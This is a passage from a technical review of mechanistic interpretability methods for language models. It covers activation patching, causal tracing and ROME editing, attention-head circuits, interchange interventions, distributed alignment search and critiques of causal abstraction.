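The most common mistake is to be off by one in the layer index. In the widely used Transformers library, the list of saved states begins with the embedding, so entry 10 is the state after ten layers. The layers themselves are numbered from zero, so the output of layer 10 is the state after eleven. Overwriting the output of layer 10 with entry 10 therefore removes that layer's contribution at the patched position. In many models the last entry has also already gone through the final normalization, so inserting it before that step normalizes it twice.

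Researchers should use the every-position test more often. If the two prompts have the same length, replacing all the states in a layer with those from the clean run must reproduce the clean output exactly, because the later layers then receive nothing from the corrupted run. *Represented but Ignored* reports that patching all positions sometimes moved the output in the opposite direction, and cites this as further evidence that the effect belongs to the answer position. That outcome is impossible with aligned inputs and a complete patch, so the first thing to check after such a result is whether the two recordings produced sequences of equal length.

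Patching the answer position at the last layer is guaranteed to succeed. Patching it two or three layers earlier will also score close to 1 in almost any model on almost any task, because the state there usually contains most of the prediction already. A high score near the top therefore adds very little information, and the useful result of a sweep at this position is the layer where the score starts to rise.

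## What patching shows about where computations happen

A patching sweep produces a grid of scores, and the highest score seems to show where the model performs the computation. Researchers have tested this interpretation most thoroughly on factual recall. If a model stores a fact in certain weights, changing those weights should be the best way to change the fact.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect). Apart from the states just before the prediction, the most effective single state to restore was at the subject's last token after layer 15. Restoring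 it recovered 8.7 points, or 47 percent of the loss.

They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, in windows of adjacent layers. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The 6.6 points are the combined effect of a whole window of MLPs, and Zhang and Nanda found that the peak is much less distinct when the subject is replaced with another real subject instead of being corrupted with noise.

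A further test distinguishes the state that holds a fact from the blocks that produce it. Meng and colleagues recorded what each MLP added at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that position as before, but held the MLPs there at their recorded outputs so that they could not respond to it. Suppose the state after layer 5 identifies the Space Needle but does not yet include Seattle. Restoring it normally helps the model answer "Seattle" because later MLPs can still supply the city. With those MLPs frozen, restoring the state should no longer help. If the state after layer 25 already includes Seattle, freezing the MLPs should make little difference.

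The results followed this pattern. With MLP outputs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. However, the MLPs had computed the frozen outputs from a noisy subject, so interference from those outputs may explain some of the loss at low layers. The comparison with attention only partly controls for this, because attention contributed little at this position even without freezing.

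From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a state that identifies a subject and adds properties of that subject the model memorized in training. The additions accumulate at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

To test this, they edited the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of one MLP as a memory W that maps a key vector k to a value vector v. The key is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts that end with the subject. To find the new value, ROME optimizes the MLP's output so that the model predicts a chosen answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. It then changes W so that Wk = v, while changing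 W's outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the other keys are spread equally over all directions, the change to W is (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k). For example, if W is the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3), the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). It maps k to v and still maps the perpendicular key (0, 1) to itself.

On a standard editing test with 10,000 facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2 to 99.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6 percent, so a successful edit alone is little evidence of where the model had stored the facts. Finding the location requires comparing edits at different places in the model.

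### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

This comparison is the subject of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). They selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five adjacent MLP layers, taking the best token position. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers and scored the edit as a share of the possible gain:

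(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and edit scores was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods changed them successfully at layers 4 to 9.

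These percentages partly reflect how rarely ROME fails. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7 percent must come from the gap between the last layer and the others. This left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran experiments in which the scores varied more, comparing four editing methods on five versions of the problem. The versions are shown here with their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

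| Version | Subject | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Unchanged | Raise the probability of "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Unchanged | Raise the probability of whatever the model answers under noise |
| Fact Erasure | Unchanged | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Unchanged | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | Noise added | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

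Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link was clearest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 elsewhere. Fact Forcing is the version most like causal tracing, since both restore the right answer after the subject has been damaged with noise. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to this noise, because the other four versions gave similar results even though they differed in their targets and in whether the edit raised or lowered the target's probability. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

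Hase and colleagues' explanation is that information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues made a similar conjecture, that any middle MLP could hold any fact, and supported it with earlier work in which reordering layers did little harm. Hase and colleagues cite work in which arbitrary swaps did great damage, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

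### What remains of the claim about facts

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing identified something real. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and editing MLPs works better than editing attention. It is therefore still defensible to claim that the subject's last token and the early-to-middle MLPs play a special role in recall, but the evidence doesn't support using a particular fact's trace to choose which layer to edit.

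The claim about averages has held up in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the tracing in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLPs. In the two diffusion models, Park and Jo also set the MLP outputs there to zero, ten layers at a time. The windows that did the most damage were nearly the same ones that restored the most in tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, so the site was important by tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

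Park and Jo also edited each range of layers and compared the success rates with the tracing scores. In LLaDA the two rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but in Dream they did not. The LLaDA result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings because the correlation is between averages over many facts. Layers with higher average tracing scores can have higher average editing success even if differences in tracing scores between individual facts don't predict how well the edits work.

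Which blocks matter for factual recall also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced recall to MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA models but to early attention layers in Qwen models. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributed in Qwen2.5-7B, but less than the MLPs.

For single facts, even the wording of the prompt can move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing, the trace for the Eiffel Tower peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The peaks for two phrasings about the Space Needle were four layers apart. These are only two landmarks, but if a fact were stored at one layer, the peak should not move when the wording changes.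 This instability may also partly explain why traces failed to predict edits, since noise weakens a measurement's correlations, but knowing this does not help an experimenter choose a layer for a single fact.

### Three meanings of "local"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three places that often differ: the state that contains the information, the component that computes it, and the place where a change can alter the output.

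Suppose that in a 24-layer model, the MLP in layer 8 adds "Paris" to the state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". A head in layer 16 then copies it to "in", and nothing else reads it. Only one component computes the city, but 26 states contain it: those at "Tower" after layers 8 to 24, and those at "in" after layers 16 to 24. Replacing the state at "Tower" with one that contains "Rome" changes the answer only up to layer 15, because the head in layer 16 has read the old value by then. A probe would still detect the city in the nine later states at "Tower", although changing them has no effect. Changing the state at "Tower" after layer 3 can also change the answer, even though the city is not there yet, because a state that identifies the Colosseum causes the MLP in layer 8 to add "Rome" instead.

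| Question | Suitable test | Result for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information sit? | Probe each state; patch whole states to see which ones later layers use | By the middle layers, a usable form is at the subject's last token |
| Where does the model compute it? | Patch or ablate one component's output; restore its input while holding its output fixed | Mainly early-to-middle MLPs, with early attention important in some Qwen models |
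| Where is a change effective? | Make the same change at every candidate site and compare | Almost any layer of GPT-J for ROME, except the last |

Causal tracing of residual states helps answer the first question, and freezing the MLPs helps answer the second. Hase and colleagues tested the third and found that the answers to the first two were a poor guide to it. Their result also applies to the many studies that check a claimed location by editing there. A successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice, because the same edit might have worked equally well elsewhere.

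### A circuit of attention heads

Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification gives the most detailed account of where a language model carries out each step of a task. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model has to choose the right name and copy it rather than recall anything from its weights.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits of GPT-2 small. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, which make up 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

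1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal by a different route, using information that previous-token heads have moved to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
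3. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers, which act only when the regular ones fail.

Wang and colleagues used other evidence besides patching to identify these roles. To check that name movers copy names, they took the state at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. This gives the logits that the head would produce if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This is direct evidence about what the heads compute, whereas patching would show only that their outputs matter.

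The figure of 1.1 percent makes the task look more local than it is, because it counts only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact. The model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later MLPs together. The circuit therefore needs MLPs outside it to do the task, though testing them one at a time would have suggested that nearly all of them were unnecessary. The circuit also failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests, and a different corruption would have identified partly different heads.

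### Late effects and null results

Newer studies often patch only the position where the model produces its answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a misleading addition to the prompt. In this case, the addition suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Gautam and colleagues took the residual state at the final prompt token from a version of Gemma-3-4B with this training and inserted it into the version without it, on the same prompt. At layer 26 of 34, this one patch recovered 78 percent of the accuracy gained in training.

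The patched model answered 78 percent of questions correctly, but only on prompts selected because the untrained model followed the suggestion and the trained one answered correctly. The untrained model scores 0 percent on these prompts by construction, and the trained model 100 percent, so the patch cannot lower the untrained model's accuracy. If the patch merely stopped the model from following the suggestion, and the model then picked at random among the three remaining options, it would still score 33 percent. Patching in the trained model's state from an unrelated question would show how much of the improvement comes from this kind of disruption. Applying the patch on prompts that the untrained model already answers correctly would show how much damage it does.

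It is also unclear what the patch transfers. Layers 22 to 32 accounted for most of the recovery, and early layers for very little. By layer 26, the state at the final token may already contain the trained model's answer, in which case the patch would transfer the answer without showing where training changed the computation. States from a model trained on its outputs instead of its internal states recovered little, but this is weak evidence that the patch is specific to one kind of training, because training on outputs had hardly worked on Gemma-3-4B. Both before and after that training, a suggestion raised the rate at which the model chose the suggested answer by 52 percentage points, so those states had few right answers to transfer.

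Gautam and colleagues also added a vector to the model's activations at one layer, then subtracted all the resulting change in the residual stream at a later layer. The vector's effect disappeared almost entirely, and they conclude that the residual stream transmits it. But a complete subtraction restores the stream to exactly what it was without the vector, so the effect has to disappear. The experiment is therefore a good test of the code, but it does not show where the mechanism is.

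Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found effects only late in the network. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions such as what the capital of France is, and told it not to use the expected word. For 250 prompts, Rana took the state at the position where the answer begins and replaced it with the state from the same question without the ban. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In prompts where the model had obeyed, the effect began at layer 18 and reached +0.38 at layer 27, the last. In prompts where it had disobeyed, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, because the ban had tended to make the word more likely in those prompts. The informative result is the start of the effect at layer 18, since replacing the final state must reproduce the other prompt's prediction, which makes the 0.38 just the average difference between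 the two prompts.

The first 18 layers may still process the ban, despite the null result at the answer position. After a patch at layer 10, the state at the answer position comes from a run without the ban, but the states at the words "Do not use" and "Paris" are unchanged. Heads in layers 11 to 27 can still attend to those words from the answer position and restore the information about the ban. If the model normally moves this information to the answer position in layers 18 to 25, a patch at layer 10 comes too early to remove it. Rana gives the same explanation. A null result at one position shows only that the state there was not necessary at that layer, given the information still available at other positions.

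To find where the ban is in the lower layers, an experimenter has to patch the positions that contain it, replacing their activations with those from a harmless instruction of the same token length. The experimenter also has to patch later positions, because the information may have moved to a comma or a formatting token before reaching the answer position. If the effect of patching falls at the instruction and rises at the answer position over the same layers, those layers probably move the information.

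Coding errors can also produce null results. Rana reran all the experiments for a second version of the paper because, among other errors, the first had reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified. The results in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* by Marín (2026) are more puzzling. The paper uses 300 questions, each followed by either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. Marín replaced the input to one layer in the incorrect run with the corresponding input from the correct run, and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about zero, and in Mistral 7B it was between 0.16 and 0.23 depending on depth, with standard deviations of nearly 1. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 at every layer and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

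Marín excludes StableLM because patching the input to its first layer restored the answer, arguing that a valid patch could not do this. Marín attributes the result to an indexing error that misaligned the saved states with StableLM's layers, so the code inserted nearly final states at every layer. Marín considers the null result in the other two models consistent with processing spread over many layers.

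But if the two runs differ only in their last token, as the method describes, correctly patching the full state at that position must give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer. Causal masking makes all the earlier states identical in the two runs, so nothing from the incorrect run remains after the patch. At the first layer, the patch is equivalent to typing the other token. StableLM's uniform recovery of 1.38 is therefore wrong too, but it is closer to the expected result than the near-zero values in the other two models. The code may have patched the wrong position. The runs may also have differed in more than one token, as the sample answers in the paper's appendix are whole sentences. Until the cause is known, neither the null result nor the StableLM result is evidence about where a model rejects a wrong answer.

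## Testing a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions

Patching can show that a state affects the answer without showing what the state represents. A researcher can test a claim about what a network computes by writing it as an algorithm, making the same change in the algorithm and the network, and checking whether both give the same answer. This test is stricter than checking whether a logit difference changed, because the algorithm predicts the exact output after every change.

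### One swap, worked through

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm is (a + b) + c. The causal model has inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 9, its value on the source input, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

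To do the same in the network, the experimenter needs an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations there correspond to each value. Suppose the alignment assigns S to the state at one token after layer 10. The experimenter patches this state from the source run into the base run and reads the network's answer. An answer of 12 matches the algorithm's. An answer of 6 would mean that the patch changed nothing, 15 would mean that the state carried everything about the source, and 9 would mean that it carried only one of the three numbers.

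Two other algorithms also predict 12. If the network adds b and c first and the state holds that sum, the swap gives 1 + 11 = 12. If it adds a and c first, the swap gives 10 + 2 = 12. All three algorithms predict 12 because every source number is 3 larger than its base number. With (2, 4, 6) as the source, they predict 9, 11 and 10. A swap is evidence for an algorithm only over alternatives that predict a different output, so it helps to list the alternatives before choosing the pairs.

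Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define causal abstraction as agreement under all such matching interventions:

τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, I ← i sets part I of the network to the value i, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Several closely related definitions exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus about which one suits which situation. In practice, experimenters set I only to values it has when the network runs on real inputs.

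A network rarely matches an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If it does so on 830 of 1,000 sampled pairs, the IIA is 0.83, subject to sampling error. How good that score is depends on how often the swap should change the answer. If the algorithm predicts no change on 60 percent of the pairs, a patch that does nothing scores 0.60. The network's accuracy without a patch also matters, because a model that often gets sums wrong will usually still get them wrong when patched.

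### Distributed alignment search

The simplest alignments assign each variable to its own set of neurons. This can miss a variable that the network clearly represents, as a tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are 1.

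With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first variable to its source value makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". The hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But if we rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and rotate the result forward again, we get (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, and the first test failed only because it used the wrong coordinates.

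Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduce, learns the coordinates:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a site in the network (such as the residual state at one token and layer) and a block size k.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the state (and may reflect it) without changing its length. The first k coordinates of the rotated state are the block for the variable.
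3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both states. Take the block from the source and all other coordinates from the base, then rotate back. If P is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and zeroes the rest, the patched state is Rᵀ[(I − P)R·h(base) + P·R·h(source)].
4. Look up the algorithm's answer for this swap. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to that answer. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss over many pairs, leaving the network's weights alone.
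5. Freeze R and measure the IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

For a block of one coordinate, the patch moves the state along a single direction. Suppose the base state is (3, 4), the source state is (−2, 5), and the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base has a component of 5 along this direction and the source has 2.8, so the patch adds −2.2 times the direction and gives (1.68, 2.24). The patch doesn't change the base state at right angles to the direction. If every variable has its own block, the activity outside those blocks should be irrelevant to the behavior. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an explicit leftover block for this activity.

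Step 4 trains R to produce the results the experimenter hopes to see, so DAS is useful for finding a variable but risky to rely on for confirming it. Even a linear search can find a direction that affects the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

A block can also get a perfect score without representing the proposed variable itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to two tasks and reached an IIA of 100 percent on both. In the first, hierarchical equality, the network is given four objects and has to decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The second is the entailment task that Geiger, Richardson and Potts had used with BERT, and the proposed variable was again the relation between the two words that differ ("dog" entails "mammal"). In the entailment network, the block split into two parts, one for the identity of each word.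 Swapping both identities also swaps the relation between them, so every swap agreed with the algorithm even though the network had not yet computed the relation at that site. In the equality network, the block for "the first two match" did not split into the separate objects, which is much better evidence that the network computes the comparison as a separate step.

### Four algorithms for one task in Alpaca

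In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an item's price, and told it to say yes only if the price was within the range. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly and therefore give the same answers when there is no intervention.

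| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.85 or more | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus: is it below the upper limit? | 0.85 or more | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

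Swaps are most informative when the predicted answer differs from both original answers. Suppose the limits are 1.30 and 8.55, the base price is 1.00 and the source price is 9.50. Alpaca should say no to both prices. If we move only the value of "above the lower limit" from the source to the base, the algorithm predicts yes, because the base price is already below the upper limit. A patch that carried over the source's final answer would give no.

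DAS requires a choice of block size, and Alpaca's 4,096-wide states allow 4,096 possible sizes. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns the size during training. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to take from the source. Training adjusts the block's boundary along with the rotation and gradually pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. In evaluation, every weight is exactly 0 or 1.

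The two boundary algorithms clearly did better, and they are compatible, since one is a less detailed version of the other. Their IIA could exceed the task accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrected one of Alpaca's mistakes. The alignment also held when Wu and colleagues changed the inputs and instructions. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. An IIA of 0.72 is about halfway between the random baseline of 0.60 and the task accuracy, and the search covered only seven layers and the tokens from the price onward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a search can easily miss an alignment that exists.

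### What the MIB benchmark found

DAS is one of several ways to look for a variable inside a state. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares them on the same models, algorithms and pairs of inputs. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, with a variable for the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, while in 30 + 47 it is 0. Moving the carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

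The methods differ in which units they swap. The crudest swaps the whole state. Masking learns which individual neurons to swap. One variant learns a mask over principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. Another learns a mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each state as a combination of a few out of many thousands of learned directions. DAS learns the directions it swaps. The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in parentheses.

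| Method | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | Carried one, Llama-3.1 8B | Carried one, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) | 31 (37) |
| Mask over neurons | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) | 33 (45) |
| Mask over principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) | 33 (45) |
| Mask over SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) | 32 (46) |
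| Whole state | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) | 30 (36) |

The first column comes from multiple-choice questions. The algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. The two steps can be tested separately if the source's right answer is in second place and its letters differ from the base's. Moving the position from the source to the base should make the model give the base's second letter, while moving the answer letter should make it give the source's. DAS separated the position from the answer letter in many layers. In Gemma-2, patching the whole state reached 100 percent for the answer letter at the best layer but averaged only 62 percent across layers, because at other layers it also moves the position.

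Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS works best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. Most of their results support this, but SAE features were slightly ahead of neurons for continents, and DAS did not lead on the carried 1 in Gemma-2. They point out that DAS's high ranking is unsurprising, because it is the only method that builds its units from the algorithm's predictions. The masks choose among units that already exist.

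No method convincingly found the variable for the carried 1. Going by the benchmark's description of its pairs, a patch that did nothing would be right about a quarter of the time, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 scores as chance level. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way that no linear method can separate. IIA alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

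### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an algorithm is roughly right everywhere or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and find a candidate alignment. They then link two inputs if swaps between them, in both directions, give the output the algorithm predicts, and search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, because any search for inputs that agree will find some by chance.

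In their simplest example, they trained a small GPT-2 to evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each part is true half the time. The proposed algorithm had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs then fell into two groups, one where "o₁ and o₂" was false and one where it was true.

The split would be explained if the site carries only o₃. Since "o₁ and o₂" is true for a quarter of all inputs, two random inputs agree on it with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. When they agree, swapping o₃ always produces the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. When they disagree, the swap produces that answer half the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.625 + 0.375/2 = 0.81, close to the measured value. So the intermediate score came from a missing variable rather than from noise. Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm, repeated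 the procedure at an earlier site, and recovered the remaining steps.

They tested how a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, answers questions such as "Who filled a cup?" after a list of ten similar statements. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs passed in both directions, and the good group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. The IIA was 90 percent among new inputs that a classifier selected by position alone, and 98 percent when the classifier used SAE features instead. The algorithm therefore describes the model well at the ends of the list and poorly in the middle, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

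A high score within a group means little if the swaps in that group should never change the answer. For the language spoken in a city, a learned subspace in Llama-3.1-8B had an overall IIA of 14.3 percent, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should not change the answer, so a patch that does nothing would pass every test within either group. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The same problem affects the group in the logic task where "o₁ and o₂" is true, since the final answer is then always true. It would help to report the share of swaps in each group that should change the answer.

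### The argument that any network fits any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

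1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is hard to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because the output layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but such cases seem rare in practice.

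The addition example illustrates why the result holds. Suppose the network has memorized the sum for every triple and never computes a + b. By the second condition, the state identifies the triple. An unrestricted map can therefore rewrite the state for (1, 2, 3) as the value 3 for S and a code for the whole input, and the state for (4, 5, 6) as the value 9 and another code. The swap combines 9 with the code for (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, so the map can turn it back into any state. By the third condition, some state makes the network answer 12, and the map sends the combination to that state. The same construction makes every swap agree with (a + b) + c, but the addition takes place in the map.

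To test whether such maps can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network stores its comparisons. With the reversible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The most complex map exceeded 80 percent IIA even on untrained networks with random weights.

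They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task from Wang and colleagues. The proposed variable was whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the maps also aligned the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately after full training. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training. These networks violate the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover.

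The result creates what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect IIA. They also have no principled way to choose a class of maps between these extremes.

### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is to keep the maps linear. Experiments on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model support this restriction. The interchange intervention accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own accuracy during training and approached 100 percent only in the trained model. A linear map has much less capacity to do the task itself, so a high score has to come largely from the network. However, researchers who restrict the maps this way still accept the main objection, that causal abstraction needs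 a separate assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear assumption but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may do part of the task themselves. The practical remedy is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores.

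Linearity may not be exactly the right restriction either. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a representation in which each concept already has its own block of coordinates. They prove that the match between blocks and concepts survives any reversible change inside a block, linear or not, and any reordering of the coordinates. Any change outside this class breaks the match for at least one abstraction. Suppose two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each stand for their own concept, and we replace x₁ with a coordinate y₁ that is 1 when the two differ. Setting the first concept to 0 now means copying x₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value. By this result, the match depends on whether a map mixes the concepts, and a rotation, though linear, can mix them. But the theorem assumes the correct blocks are given, so an experimenter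 cannot use it to decide which of two competing maps found them.

Another reply is to demand that the alignment work on new inputs. The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their maps on different sets of names, the IIA on the new names was low. Experimenters can use this kind of test, and MIB's private test data for the indirect-object task includes names and objects absent from its public data. However, the maps that aligned random networks perfectly had also passed a test on held-out examples with familiar names. Held-out data should therefore contain new values of the variables or new phrasings, not only new pairs of familiar ones. Even then, a map may generalize only partly, and no theorem establishes how much generalization is enough to rule out a map that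 computes the algorithm itself.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's conclusion. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some reversible change of variables. If any such change is allowed, a network does implement every algorithm for its task. This notion of implementation is weak and does not guarantee a good explanation, but they defend it because it still guarantees a way to intervene on the network that has exactly the effects the algorithm predicts.

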